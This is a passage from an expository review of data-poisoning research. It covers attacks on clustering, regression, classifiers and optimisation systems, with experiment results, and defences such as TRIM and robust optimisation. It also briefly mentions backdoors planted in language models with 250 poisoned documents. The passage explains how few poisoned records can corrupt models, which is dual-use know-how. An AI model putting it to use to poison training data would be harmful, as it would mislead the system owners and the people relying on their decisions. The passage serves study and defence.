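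Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo also tried their own method of searching for the change, under the same limit on its size.

| Data | Method | Records | Misplaced, Chhabra and colleagues | Misplaced, Cinà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 1, 64 pixels | Ward's | 363 | 24 | 24 |
| Digits 9 and 8, 64 pixels | Ward's | 354 | 21 | 21 |
| Digits 4 and 1, 784 pixels | Ward's | 400 | 11 | 12 |
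| Digits 3 and 2, 784 pixels | Ward's | 400 | 2 | 12 |
| Wheat kernels | K-means | 140 | 2 | 2 |
| Hand postures | K-means | 400 | 5 | 5 |

For the digits 3 and 2, the attack found by the new search caused six times as many images to be misplaced and altered about 30 pixels instead of 413. An attack that does little damage is therefore weak evidence that a clustering method is safe, because a better search might find a more damaging one.

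None of these datasets has more than 400 records, and the effect on k-means would probably be negligible in a much larger one. Chhabra and colleagues prove that removing one record from a cluster of n moves the centre by 1/(n − 1) of the record's distance from it. With a thousand times as many records spread in the same way, the boundary between the clusters would move about a thousandth as far but have a thousand times as many records close to it, so the attacker would still misplace only about four other records. That would be 0.001% of 400,000 records, compared with 1% of 400. The exception is a dataset with two almost equally good groupings, where one record can make k-means switch from one to the other and change whether half of all pairs of records share a cluster.

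### Attacks without knowledge of the algorithm

Cinà and colleagues designed their attack mainly for altering many records at once. The attacker can see the data and submit altered versions to the clustering system, but knows nothing about the algorithm. The attack finds harmful changes through a search modelled on evolution. It keeps a collection of possible changes, selects for those that do the most damage with the least alteration, and combines and randomly varies them. The main experiments used 110 submissions.

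Cinà and colleagues tested an attack on 1,600 pictures of boots and shirts, 1,600 photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and cars, and 1,400 messages from online newsgroups about baseball and gun politics. On all three, the clusterings differed more from the originals as the attacker altered more records or made larger changes to them. Some of these attacks were large. In the clothing experiment, the attacker could alter up to 60% of one cluster, which was 30% of the whole dataset. K-means was less affected than spectral clustering, which first converts the data into a network of similarities. For the messages, the researchers ran k-means from 20 random starts and kept the best result by a standard measure of quality, but the attack still worked. Repeated starts protect against a bad choice of starting centres, but they don't help if the altered data make a different grouping score best.

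The attacker doesn't need the exact dataset. In another test, Cinà and colleagues designed the changes using one random sample of clothing pictures and applied them to a second, and the clustering still got worse. Several classifiers trained on clean pictures also misclassified images altered to disrupt k-means, although that is an evasion attack, not poisoning.

### Which algorithms the same poison affects

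DBSCAN is a popular method for finding clusters of any shape. It has two settings, a distance and a minimum number of points. It calls a point dense if at least that many points lie within that distance of it, and it joins dense points that are within the same distance of each other. In 2015, Crussell and Kegelmeyer devised an attack that merges clusters of the attacker's choice by adding points that form bridges between them. A single point may not be enough, because each part of the bridge needs enough neighbours to count as dense. The number of points needed depends on the width of the gap and the two settings, so a larger dataset gives no extra protection if the analyst keeps the settings the same.

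In *Sonic*, Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) attacked HDBSCAN*, a successor to DBSCAN that varies the distance with the local density. Sonic uses the same kind of evolutionary search as Cinà and colleagues, but tests each change on a faster substitute algorithm, which updates an existing clustering instead of starting again. Villani and colleagues then ran six algorithms on the poisoned data to see whether the damage carried over. They used about 4,000 images of the digits 0 and 4, and about 2,300 newsgroup messages on four topics.

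The table uses adjusted mutual information to show how closely each clustering of the poisoned data matched the clustering of the clean data. The score is 1 when two clusterings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The attacks with a 10% share also allowed larger changes to each record.

| Algorithm | Digits, 1% altered | Digits, 10% altered | Messages, 5% altered | Messages, 10% altered |
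|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward's | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Altering about 40 of 4,000 images almost completely changed the results of the three methods that rely on chains of close neighbours, but barely affected the other three (complete, average and Ward's linkage). Those three also changed little when the poison was designed for them. When Villani and colleagues ran the slower search directly against them with the same 1% limit, the scores fell only to between 0.96 and 0.98. With a 10% limit, they fell to about 0.65.

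The scores for DBSCAN and single linkage hardly change as the attack grows. The smaller attack had probably already done nearly all the damage possible. If so, fewer than 40 images might have been enough. But the clean clusterings may also have been so fragile that almost any change would have disrupted them, and the results in the table are consistent with either explanation.

In Chhabra and colleagues' experiment, altering one image caused Ward's method to misplace 23 others, whereas altering 40 images had no effect in Villani and colleagues' experiment. The data probably explain much of the difference. Villani and colleagues kept only the images closest to the average 0 and the average 4, so few genuine images lay near the boundary between the two digits. Chhabra and colleagues used pairs of digits that are easier to confuse and altered an image right at the boundary. Biggio and colleagues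 had also selected typical digits for their 2013 experiments. Messier data might well be easier to poison than these results suggest.

Software had turned each newsgroup message into a list of 150 numbers, and Sonic changed those numbers directly instead of changing the words. An attacker on a real newsgroup would have to write a message that produced the desired numbers, which may be difficult or impossible. The malware experiment with Malheur is more convincing in this respect, because every change corresponded to behaviour that a programmer could add.

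### From thousands of records to millions

The largest real datasets in these experiments contain about 4,000 records. Sonic is meant to make larger tests possible, and it ran about 27 times as fast as the search that reclusters everything when 1% of the digits were altered. But Villani and colleagues measured its speed on artificial datasets of at most 5,000 records, so the effect of attacks on datasets with millions of records can only be inferred.

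The long search for effective poison does little to protect a very large system, because an attacker can design the poison on a small sample from the same source, as Cinà and colleagues did with 1,600 pictures. With single linkage and a fixed cut-off, poisoned records can merge two clusters by bridging the gap between them, and the number needed depends mainly on the records on either side of the gap. An attack that takes 25 poisoned records in a dataset of 500, or 5%, could therefore take about as many in a dataset of a million. K-means should hold up better when the clusters are well separated and values are limited to a fixed range, because the damage then depends on the poisoned share of the data.

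However, very large systems may not use single linkage in this simple form, because a million records make about 500 billion pairs and comparing them all is slow. Malheur offers prototypes for this reason. A bridge point might never become a prototype, or it might become one and affect the clustering more than an ordinary record would. The Malheur experiment ran with prototypes switched off, so it didn't test either possibility.

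These experiments also took place offline, on copies of data and software, with no operator to notice that 40 malware families had become five. In the 2026 version of their paper, published in *Information Sciences*, Villani and colleagues list uses of DBSCAN and its relatives that include finding fraudulent transactions, detecting accounts that impersonate brands on social media, and recognising obstacles for self-driving cars. A fraudster can add data by making transactions, and an impersonator can do so by opening accounts, but poisoning a car's obstacle detection would mean interfering with what its sensors record.

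## How do a few records mislead a model fitted by minimising its error?

Clustering uses records without right answers, but most models that predict prices, filter e-mail or recognise handwriting learn from records that include them. Fitting such a model means minimising its loss, and an attacker who adds or alters records changes where the minimum lies. One record can move the minimum a long way or hardly at all, depending on the values the record can take and how steeply the loss on the clean records rises away from its own minimum.

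### A problem inside a problem

The attacker leaves the fitting procedure alone and chooses some of the records. This gives the attacker a problem that contains the owner's problem:

choose P to maximise A(θ_P), where θ_P is the θ that minimises L(C ∪ P, θ).

Here C is the set of clean records, P is the set of poisoned ones, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. L is the loss on both sets together, so θ_P is the model the owner ends up with. A is the attacker's score for that model. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, use this form to study regression, the prediction of a number. In an availability attack, A is the model's error on clean records not used for training. In a targeted attack, A covers only the chosen cases and rises as the model's answers approach the ones the attacker wants.

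As with clustering, refitting the model to test every possible set of records would take far too long. In most attacks, the attacker instead starts with a crude record, such as a genuine one with the wrong label. The attacker estimates how a small change to that record would alter the fitted model, makes the change that raises the score most, and repeats.

### One record against a fitted line

Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by a single number, the slope b. On a graph, this is a straight line through the origin. The slope that minimises the sum of squared errors is

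b = (sum of xy) / (sum of x²).

Suppose 99 clean records have x spread evenly between −1 and 1, with y equal to x. For a line through the origin, the least-squares slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². Both sums are about 33, so the slope is 1. An attacker then adds one record at x = 10, y = −10, which subtracts 100 from the first sum and adds 100 to the second. The slope becomes −67/133, or about −0.5. The model now predicts that y falls as x rises, although y rises with x in 99 of the 100 records.

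A larger dataset doesn't prevent this if the attacker can choose any values. With a million clean records spread in the same way, one record at (1,000, −1,000) also changes the slope to −0.5.

If the system accepts only values between −1 and 1, the worst single record is (1, −1), which moves the slope from 1 to 32/34, or about 0.94. To reduce the slope to 0, the attacker needs 33 such records, a quarter of the enlarged dataset. With a million clean records, the attacker needs about 333,000, again a quarter.

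Both x and y need a limit. If only x is limited, a single record at (1, −50) changes the slope to −0.5. If only y is limited, a record at (33, −1) makes the line flat. Its y value is unremarkable, but it lies so far to the right that a small change in slope greatly changes the error there, an effect statisticians call leverage.

Minimising plain distances instead of squared ones gives the median in place of the average, and one extreme value has little effect on the median. The same change protects a fitted line from an extreme y, but not from a record with high leverage, because a record's pull on the slope then depends only on the size of its x. The 99 clean records have a combined pull of about 49.5, so the record at (10, −10), with a pull of 10, has no effect. A record at (50, −50) has a pull of 50, which outweighs the clean records and turns the slope to −1.

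### Estimating what one record does

The slope example is simple enough to solve exactly, but a model with thousands of adjustable numbers isn't. An influence function estimates the effect of one record without refitting the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. For a record added to n clean ones, the estimate is

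change in θ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ g.

The term g is the gradient of the new record's loss. It measures how quickly that loss would change if the model's numbers changed, so a record that the model already predicts perfectly does not move the model. H measures how sharply the average loss on the clean records curves upwards around its minimum. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated change small where the loss curves sharply, because moving the model there would make many clean predictions worse, and large where it curves gently.

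For the fitted line, the formula gives a change in slope of x(y − x)/33. The estimated fall for the record at (1, −1) is 0.061, close to the true fall of 0.059. For the record at (10, −10), the estimated fall is 6.1, but the true fall is 1.5. The formula assumes that the new record hardly alters the curvature, but this record multiplies it by four. Influence functions therefore predict the effect of an ordinary-looking record in a large dataset much better than the effect of an extreme one.

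Koh and Liang tested the method by removing single images from a set of 55,000 handwritten digits and retraining a simple classifier. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. The correlation between them was still 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training, which breaks the method's assumptions.

Koh and Liang also gave an example of how much a few records can matter. They trained a model on about 20,000 records to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of them had been readmitted. They deleted the records of 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children. This removed about 0.1% of the records, but the model then misclassified many children in the test data. For one of those errors, chosen at random, each of the four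 remaining children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. Koh and Liang made this change to test a debugging tool, but an attacker who deleted the same records would get the same result.

### Early attacks on classifiers

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced the first attacks to use the two-level approach on a major type of classifier. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. Records well clear of the boundary on the correct side add nothing to the model's loss, so only the others determine where the boundary lies. Their loss grows in proportion to how far they are on the wrong side.

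The simulated attacker knew the training data and the algorithm, and could choose the added record's label. The attack began with a genuine image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and gradually altered its pixels to increase the classifier's errors. Adding one such image to 100 genuine training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the example runs. Mislabelling the image without altering its pixels did much less damage. Results varied widely between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute partly to the small training sets. Each image also had 784 pixels, nearly eight times the number of training images, so the clean data probably left the classifier's boundary free to move in many directions.

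This method of calculating the effect of a change requires the owner's problem to have been solved almost exactly. It also requires calculations with a table that has a row and a column for every adjustable number, which is impractical for a neural network with hundreds of thousands of them. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that avoids both requirements. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each of which slightly reduces the loss. The method runs a limited number of these adjustments, then retraces them in reverse to work out how the poisoned record affected each one. It doesn't have to store the whole sequence, because it can reconstruct each earlier state from the later one.

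They first tested it on a spam filter trained on 100 e-mails. The attacker knew everything about the filter and could choose which of 54 words each poisoned e-mail contained. With a poison share of 15%, the error rate reached about 30% for two linear classifiers, which base their decisions on a weighted sum of the measurements, and about 25% for a small neural network. On a second dataset, of ransomware and harmless programs, the neural network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

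A larger neural network, with more than 450,000 parameters, was much harder to degrade. It was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images, about 1% of the data, hardly changed its error rate, but under the same conditions ten raised a linear classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3%. Poisoned images designed against the linear classifier had no effect on the large network.

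That is encouraging, but it was one small experiment. The attack made only two passes over its ten images, so a more thorough search might have found more damaging ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that deep networks still need systematic testing.

Their work also shows that the number of poisoned records an attacker needs depends on the attacker's aim. For a linear classifier trained on 1,000 images of all ten digits, 60 poisoned images, just under 6% of the data, nearly doubled the overall error rate. In another attack, meant only to make the classifier read 8s as 3s, 40 poisoned images, just under 4% of the data, raised the error rate for 8s from about 20% to about 50% and barely affected the other digits. The training data would have contained only about 200 genuine 3s and 8s, so the poisoned images made up roughly a sixth of the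 records most relevant to telling 3s from 8s.

### Drug doses, loans and house prices

A regression model learns to predict numbers rather than labels from a fixed list, so an attacker can also choose how wrong each answer in the training data should be. Jagielski and colleagues tested how much this matters on three public datasets. One was used to predict interest rates on loans, another to predict house prices, and the third to predict the weekly dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from patients' medical and genetic details.

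The experiments used 1,400 records from each dataset, with a third of them, about 467, for training. All values, including the one to be predicted, were rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the poisoned records had to stay in that range. The attacker added about 19 to 117 poisoned records, which made up 4% to 20% of the training set after they were added. In the main tests, the attacker knew the training data and the model.

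Most of the results concern two forms of linear regression, ridge and LASSO. Both minimise the squared error plus a penalty for large coefficients, which discourages the model from relying too heavily on any one measurement. Despite this penalty, poisoning raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times that of the clean model in the worst case.

A multiple that large partly reflects how accurate the clean model was, so the absolute error is easier to interpret. For LASSO on the house prices, the mean squared error reached 0.369 with a poison share of 12%, or about 64 records, and rose no further at 16% or 20%. Its square root is about 0.61, so a typical prediction was wrong by about 60% of the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive house. On the loan data, the typical error at 20% poison was about 19% of the range. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan records were already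 scattered around the fitted model, so the attacker had less room to place poisoned records further away.

Limiting each measurement to between 0 and 1 protects a model with many measurements less than it protects a line with one slope, because a record with extreme values in all of them can lie far from every real house. Opposite corners of the allowed range are 1.4 units apart with two measurements and 16.6 units apart with the 275 in the prepared house data. Jagielski and colleagues report that the most effective poisoned records were near such corners.

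The table shows how many patients' predicted warfarin doses changed by at least a given percentage when 20% of the training data was poisoned.

| Share of patients | LASSO, change of at least | Ridge, change of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

The paper's introduction calls some of these figures averages, but its detailed results give them as thresholds. With 8% poison, or about 41 records, half the predicted doses changed by at least 75%. No patient received these doses, and a doctor would probably question a prescription several times the usual amount. Smaller errors might be harder to notice.

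The attacker did not need the exact training data. Jagielski and colleagues also designed poisoned records using a substitute dataset and then added them to the real one. In five of six comparisons, the main attack did at least as much damage as it did when designed with the real data. In the sixth, ridge regression on the house prices, it did about half as much. A simpler attack needed only rough statistics about the data and the ability to query the model. It usually did less damage but ran in a fraction of a second.

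### Leaving out the records that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which works much like trimmed k-means. If the owner expects p poisoned records alongside n clean ones, TRIM starts with n records chosen at random and fits the model to them. It then measures the error on every record, keeps the n with the smallest errors and fits the model again. It repeats these steps until the loss stops falling.

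In the line example, suppose TRIM is run with the number of bad records set to one, and its first selection happens to include the poisoned record at (10, −10). The first fitted line has a slope of about −0.5. The poisoned record lies about 5 units from that line, while no clean record lies more than about 1.5 away. TRIM therefore discards the poisoned record, and the next fitted line has a slope of 1.

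On the three real datasets, TRIM brought the error to within 1% of the clean model's, or below it, for both ridge and LASSO. Older methods did much worse. On the house prices, the attack increased the error of ridge regression 60-fold. Huber regression, which squares small errors but counts large ones at their actual size, more than tripled the error compared with using no defence. RONI, which removes records that individually make the model worse, increased it by 18%. Such methods struggle because each poisoned record may look ordinary and do little harm alone.

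These tests favoured TRIM because they gave it the number of poisoned records and used attacks designed against undefended models rather than attacks adapted to trimming.

TRIM also has a guarantee on its error. Let n be the number of clean records and α the number of poisoned records divided by n. If TRIM finds the selection of n records with the lowest loss, its model's mean squared error on at least (1 − α)n of the clean records is at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model fitted to the clean data alone. The n clean records are one possible selection, so the lowest loss cannot be higher than the loss of that model. At most αn of the selected records are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean, and their total squared error cannot exceed the total for the whole selection. Dividing that total by (1 − α)n instead of n gives the factor of 1/(1 − α).

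Jagielski and colleagues give the factor as 1.25 when α is 20%. An α of 20% means one poisoned record for every five clean ones, so poisoned records make up 16.7% of the data. If they made up 20% of the data, α would be 25% and the factor would be 1.33.

The guarantee covers only some of the clean records. With 467 clean records and 117 poisoned ones, it covers about 350 of the clean ones, and the model's errors on the other 117 could be of any size. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the errors on covered and uncovered records should be similar when α is small. But the covered records are the ones TRIM kept because they fitted well, so a minority that follows a different pattern could easily be among those left out. Trimmed k-means can likewise leave out a small genuine cluster that looks like a group of outliers.

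The guarantee also depends on finding the best selection, which TRIM may fail to do. Suppose the poisoned record in the line example is at (50, −50). If TRIM's first selection includes it, the fitted line has a slope of about −0.97 and passes within 1.3 units of the poisoned record. The clean records at either end are almost 2 units from the line, so TRIM discards one of them instead and keeps the wrong line. A random first selection of 99 of the 100 records would include the poisoned record 99% of the time. Limiting values to between −1 and 1 prevents this failure, because a poisoned record then has too little leverage to pull the line close to it.

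### Why one prediction can take fewer records than overall accuracy

A simple calculation shows why an attacker usually needs a sizeable share of the data to spoil a model's general accuracy. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the average loss on n clean records by Δ. The owner's software will choose the worse model only if its total loss on all the data is no higher than that of the clean model. The extra loss on the clean records, nΔ, must therefore be offset by lower losses on the poisoned ones. If switching to the worse model lowers the loss on each poisoned record by at most B, the number of poisoned records must be at least

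nΔ/B.

If values have no limit, neither does B, and one poisoned record may be enough. Otherwise, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of clean records. In the line example with values between −1 and 1, flattening the line adds 33 to the loss on the clean records. Each poisoned record at (1, −1) has a squared error of 4 on the original line and 1 on the flat one, a difference of 3, so the attacker needs at least 11 such records. The actual number is 33, because the flat line must have a lower total loss than lines of every other slope, including the original.

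Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, describe an attacker who chooses a desired corrupted model, then repeatedly adds the record whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the desired one. They prove that the fitted model approaches the desired one if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the model includes a suitable penalty. The attacker knows all the clean data and can choose any permitted values and labels for the added records. The number of records that the theorem allows for depends partly on how much worse the desired model performs on the clean data in total, which grows with the dataset if the average difference is fixed.

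An attacker who wants to change one prediction may be able to choose a corrupted model that works almost perfectly on everything else. If such a model exists, Δ is close to zero, and so is the minimum number of poisoned records. With only one slope to adjust, no such model exists, because the prediction at x = 1 can't change without changing nearly all the others. Lowering it from 1 to 0 therefore still takes 33 records at (1, −1). A model with many adjustable numbers often has some combination of them that affects the chosen case and few others, so changing that combination adds little error on the clean records.

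Koh and Liang showed how few records this can take. They retrained only the last layer of a neural network that could already process images, using 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. The resulting classifier was right on 591 of 600 test photographs. They then tried to reverse each of those 591 predictions by making invisible changes to training images without changing their labels. Altering one image, or 0.06% of the training data, was enough for 57% of the predictions. Two images were enough for 77%, and ten, or 0.6%, for all but one. They attacked each test photograph separately with its own poisoned training set, so the 57% is the share of single-image attacks that succeeded, not the share of predictions that any one image reversed. In another test, however, one altered training image reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog.

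The attacker knew the training data, the network and the photograph to be misclassified. The changes were so small that saving the altered images in ordinary image files, which round pixel values to whole numbers, would have erased them. The experiment shows how sensitive a single prediction can be, but a real attacker would have to make larger changes. Koh and Liang note that the altered images differed much more from the originals in the network's internal measurements than in their pixels, which might make them detectable.

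They expected such attacks to become harder as training sets grow. That seems right when many of the added records resemble the chosen case, because each makes the model's output for that case harder to change. It may not hold for rare cases, since a much larger dataset can still contain very few records like them. A backdoor is an extreme example, because hardly any clean record contains its trigger. This may help to explain why, in 2025, Souly and colleagues could use the same number of poisoned documents, 250, on language models trained on very different amounts of text.

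## Can poisoned data spoil the decisions of an optimisation program?

A poisoned regression model produces wrong predictions, which are often fed into an optimisation program used to decide how much stock to order, which shares to buy or which power stations to run. The harm depends on the program's decision rule, because a small error in the data can completely change the plan under some rules, while even a large one barely affects it under others.

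### From records to decisions

Suppose an investor can see past prices, u, and must choose a set of shares, x, before knowing tomorrow's returns, θ. There are three common ways to use old records of u and θ to choose x, and *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making* (Kinsey, 2024) describes a version of each.

In the traditional predict-then-optimise approach, a model learns to forecast θ from u, usually by minimising the squared error, and a separate program finds the best x for that forecast. If the owner fits the model to poisoned records, the program still optimises correctly, but for conditions that won't occur.

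Decision-focused learning trains the forecast for the quality of the decision instead of its own accuracy. If f is the cost of a decision, θ̂ the forecast and x*(θ̂) the best decision for that forecast, training minimises the average of

f(x*(θ̂), θ) − f(x*(θ), θ),

as Farhat (2023) writes it in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*. The first term is what the decision really cost, and the second is what the best decision would have cost. Poisoned records enter at the same stage as before, but they matter only if they change decisions. A forecast trained this way can also be far from the truth and still lead to good decisions, so poor accuracy is a less reliable warning of poisoning.

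In the third approach, a neural network replaces the optimisation program. It typically learns from example problems paired with a conventional solver's answers, and then produces decisions almost instantly. Corrupted examples distort the very rule it learns for making decisions. Its decisions may also break limits such as a budget or the capacity of a power line, unless the network's design enforces those limits.

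### Ten false records and a stock order

Some programs calculate decisions directly from past records, without a forecasting model. Suppose a fish wholesaler has 1,000 daily records of demand, spread evenly between 0 and 2 tonnes, with a mean of 1 tonne. An attacker adds ten false records of 100 tonnes each, so about 1% of the data is now false.

If the wholesaler orders the average, the order rises from 1 tonne to 1.98 tonnes (2,000/1,010). If each tonne left over or short costs £1,000, the average cost of ordering the wrong amount rises from £500 to £980 a day.

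The average is often the wrong quantity to order, because shortages and leftovers rarely cost the same. In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) assume that each unit short costs b and each unit left over costs h. Ordering slightly more saves b per extra unit on days when demand exceeds the order and costs h per extra unit on other days. These effects balance when the order covers demand on a fraction b/(b + h) of days. If a tonne short costs £9,000 and a tonne left over costs £1,000, the best order is the 90th percentile of demand, or 1.8 tonnes.

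The same ten false records barely affect this order. The 90th percentile of 1,010 records is the 909th from the bottom, or about the 91st percentile of the genuine ones. The order rises from 1.80 to 1.82 tonnes, and the true cost rises by less than £1 a day. False records of a million tonnes each would have the same effect, because a percentile, like the median, depends on how many records lie above it, not how far above.

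That protection fails at very high percentiles. If the product were a medicine, a shortage might cost 199 times as much as a leftover, and the best order would be the 99.5th percentile. With the same demand figures, that is the 1,005th of the 1,010 records. The ten highest records are false, so the order jumps from 1.99 to 100. A percentile resists extreme records only if their share of the data is smaller than the share that should lie above the percentile.

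### When the program looks for the best option

Programs that compare many options are also vulnerable because they choose the option with the best estimate, and an estimate is sometimes the best because it is wrong. Researchers call this the optimizer's curse. In *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) expect contaminated data to make it worse.

Suppose a program chooses among 1,000 shares using 250 daily returns for each, and every share has gained 0.05% a day on average. An attacker adds one false return of 50% to one share's history, which raises its average to about 0.25%. A program that only maximises expected return would put all the money into that share, although the false record is only 0.0004% of the data. The investor would lose the protection of holding many shares, and anyone who already held the chosen share could sell it at a better price.

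Most investment programs have some defence against this. They may limit the amount invested in any one share, or subtract a penalty for risk, as in the economist Harry Markowitz's standard method. The false return would make the share look riskier as well as more profitable. If the share's price normally moves by about 2% a day, the false return more than triples its measured variance, so a strong enough penalty would keep the program from buying much of it.

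### Attacks aimed at the final decision

Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, tested whether an attacker could design poisoned data to damage the decision instead of the forecast. They knew of no earlier study that had tried this. Their attacker could change the observed measurements in every training record, within set limits, so the poison share was 100%. The experiments therefore don't show what a few bad records can do.

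Finding such changes is harder than attacking a regression model, because the attacker has to account for the owner's decision problem as well as the fitting of the forecast. The attacker traces how a small change in a record alters the forecast through each step of training, and then how the new forecast alters the decision through the optimisation. When the owner predicts first and then optimises, the optimisation comes only at the end. In decision-focused learning, training requires solving a separate decision problem for every record, and the attacker has to calculate how all those solutions would shift.

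The first tests used artificial datasets of 250 and 750 records and small neural networks. Attacks on the predict-then-optimise system worked. Direct attacks on the decision-focused system worked only some of the time, and Kinsey describes their computing requirements as prohibitive. However, the data poisoned to attack the predict-then-optimise system also harmed the decision-focused one, so an attacker can avoid most of the extra computation by designing the poison against the simpler system. Kinsey and colleagues also tried a method that had worked well on image classifiers, this time against a network that outputs decisions directly. It did little damage to that network and had no consistent effect on the other two systems.

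They then used real prices for 50 large US companies over 500 time steps. The attacker changed the raw prices, which corrupted the forecasting inputs, recorded returns and risk estimates at once. Poison designed against the predict-then-optimise system often harmed the decision-focused one too. Direct attacks on the decision-focused system did more damage on average than direct attacks on the predict-then-optimise one. Kinsey attributes most of that difference to the decision-focused system's better performance on clean data, which left more room for its results to worsen.

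The attacks often did less damage when the attacker was allowed to make larger changes. The same thing happened in another test, which matched scientific papers by predicting their citations. An attacker allowed to make larger changes can still make small ones, so raising the limit can't weaken the worst possible attack. The search must therefore have missed more damaging attacks.

### Neural networks that run a power grid

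Grid operators often have to work out every 15 minutes how to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading generators or power lines. A conventional solver can do this, but researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned three such networks, which differ in how they deal with the grid's physical limits:

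- The penalty method adds a charge to the training loss when a decision breaks a limit, but doesn't forbid it.
- DC3 calculates part of the decision with a network, fills in the rest so that supply and demand balance, and then makes a fixed number of corrections towards the permitted range.
- LOOP-LC passes the network's output through a formula that always gives a permitted decision.

Agah and colleagues used 200 samples from a standard test grid with 200 connection points. The attacker knew the data and roughly how the networks worked, and altered the recorded demand to make the networks call for more power than the grid needed. The attacker could change each input by up to 75% of its original value, and in the main results every input reached that limit.

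| Method | Gap from the best cost, clean | Gap from the best cost, poisoned | Distance outside the limits, clean | Distance outside the limits, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

DC3 came closest to the best cost on clean data but was furthest from it after the attack. On a real grid, decisions so far outside the limits could damage equipment or cause blackouts. LOOP-LC stayed within the limits, as its design guarantees, although its gap from the best cost nearly tripled. Two of the three authors had helped to develop LOOP-LC, so an independent comparison would be useful. The main lesson, which doesn't depend on who ran the test, is that a limit built into the calculation still holds when the training data are bad, while a limit the network has to learn may not.

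The attacker in this study altered all the data, and by a large amount, so the study is not evidence that a small amount of bad data can spoil a grid's decisions. Agah and colleagues argue that changes of 75% would be hard to notice because most of the values were small. That seems doubtful for a real grid, where operators could compare the records with ordinary patterns of demand. The route they suggest for the attack is more plausible. Developers often generate training examples in one program and transfer them to another, and an intruder could alter the files during the transfer.

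### Planning for the worst version of the data

An owner can choose decisions that would still be acceptable if some of the data were wrong, instead of trying to find the bad records. Distributionally robust optimisation does this by considering a set of datasets or probability distributions close to the recorded one. It chooses the decision whose worst average cost across that set is lowest. How well this protects against poisoned data depends on which cases the set includes.

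Bennouna and Van Parys wanted to protect against three kinds of error at once. A finite dataset may be unrepresentative by chance, every record may be slightly inaccurate, and a small share of records, α, may be completely false. More data reduces the first kind of error, but not the other two. Protection against small inaccuracies comes from replacing each record's cost with the highest cost that a permitted error could conceal. For the false records, the estimated cost of a decision becomes

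(1 − α) × (average cost over the costliest 1 − α of the records) + α × (highest possible cost).

The method discards the records that make the decision look best and replaces them with the worst case. Trimming does almost the reverse, discarding the records that fit worst.

Including the worst case makes sense because an attacker might have hidden days with very high costs. Suppose the fish wholesaler really had ten days with demand of 100 tonnes, and the attacker overwrote them with ordinary figures. An order of 1.8 tonnes would appear to cost about £900 a day, but its true cost would be more than ten times as high. The method allows for this by treating ten ordinary-looking records as if they were worst-case days.

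If the attacker instead added ten false records of 100 tonnes, the method would make the problem slightly worse, because it keeps the false records and adds ten more imaginary days of the same kind. With 100 tonnes as the highest possible demand and α set to the true poison share, the order rises from 1.82 to 1.84 tonnes. This adds little to the daily cost, but the method estimates that cost at about £18,400, when it is really about £900. If shortages cost 66 times as much as leftovers, the ordinary rule still orders about 2 tonnes, while the cautious method orders about 98.

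Bennouna and Van Parys prove that this caution is unavoidable under their assumptions. If small errors stay within a known range and fewer than a fraction α of the records are false, their method's estimate is never below the true cost, apart from errors due to chance. Any other method with the same guarantee must give an estimate at least as high for every decision. The full version of their method adds a margin for chance, and the probability that this margin is too small falls exponentially as the number of records grows. These results require a limit on how bad a single outcome can be, because otherwise the estimated cost could be infinite. In tests on real share prices, they report that their method balanced risk and return better than four standard alternatives.

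Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that methods of this general kind can increase the influence of extreme records when they should reduce it. They separate two problems that other methods combine. The training data may contain false records, and conditions may change after the owner makes the decision. They consider it sensible to allow cautiously for changed conditions, but think the owner should first limit the influence of the false records.

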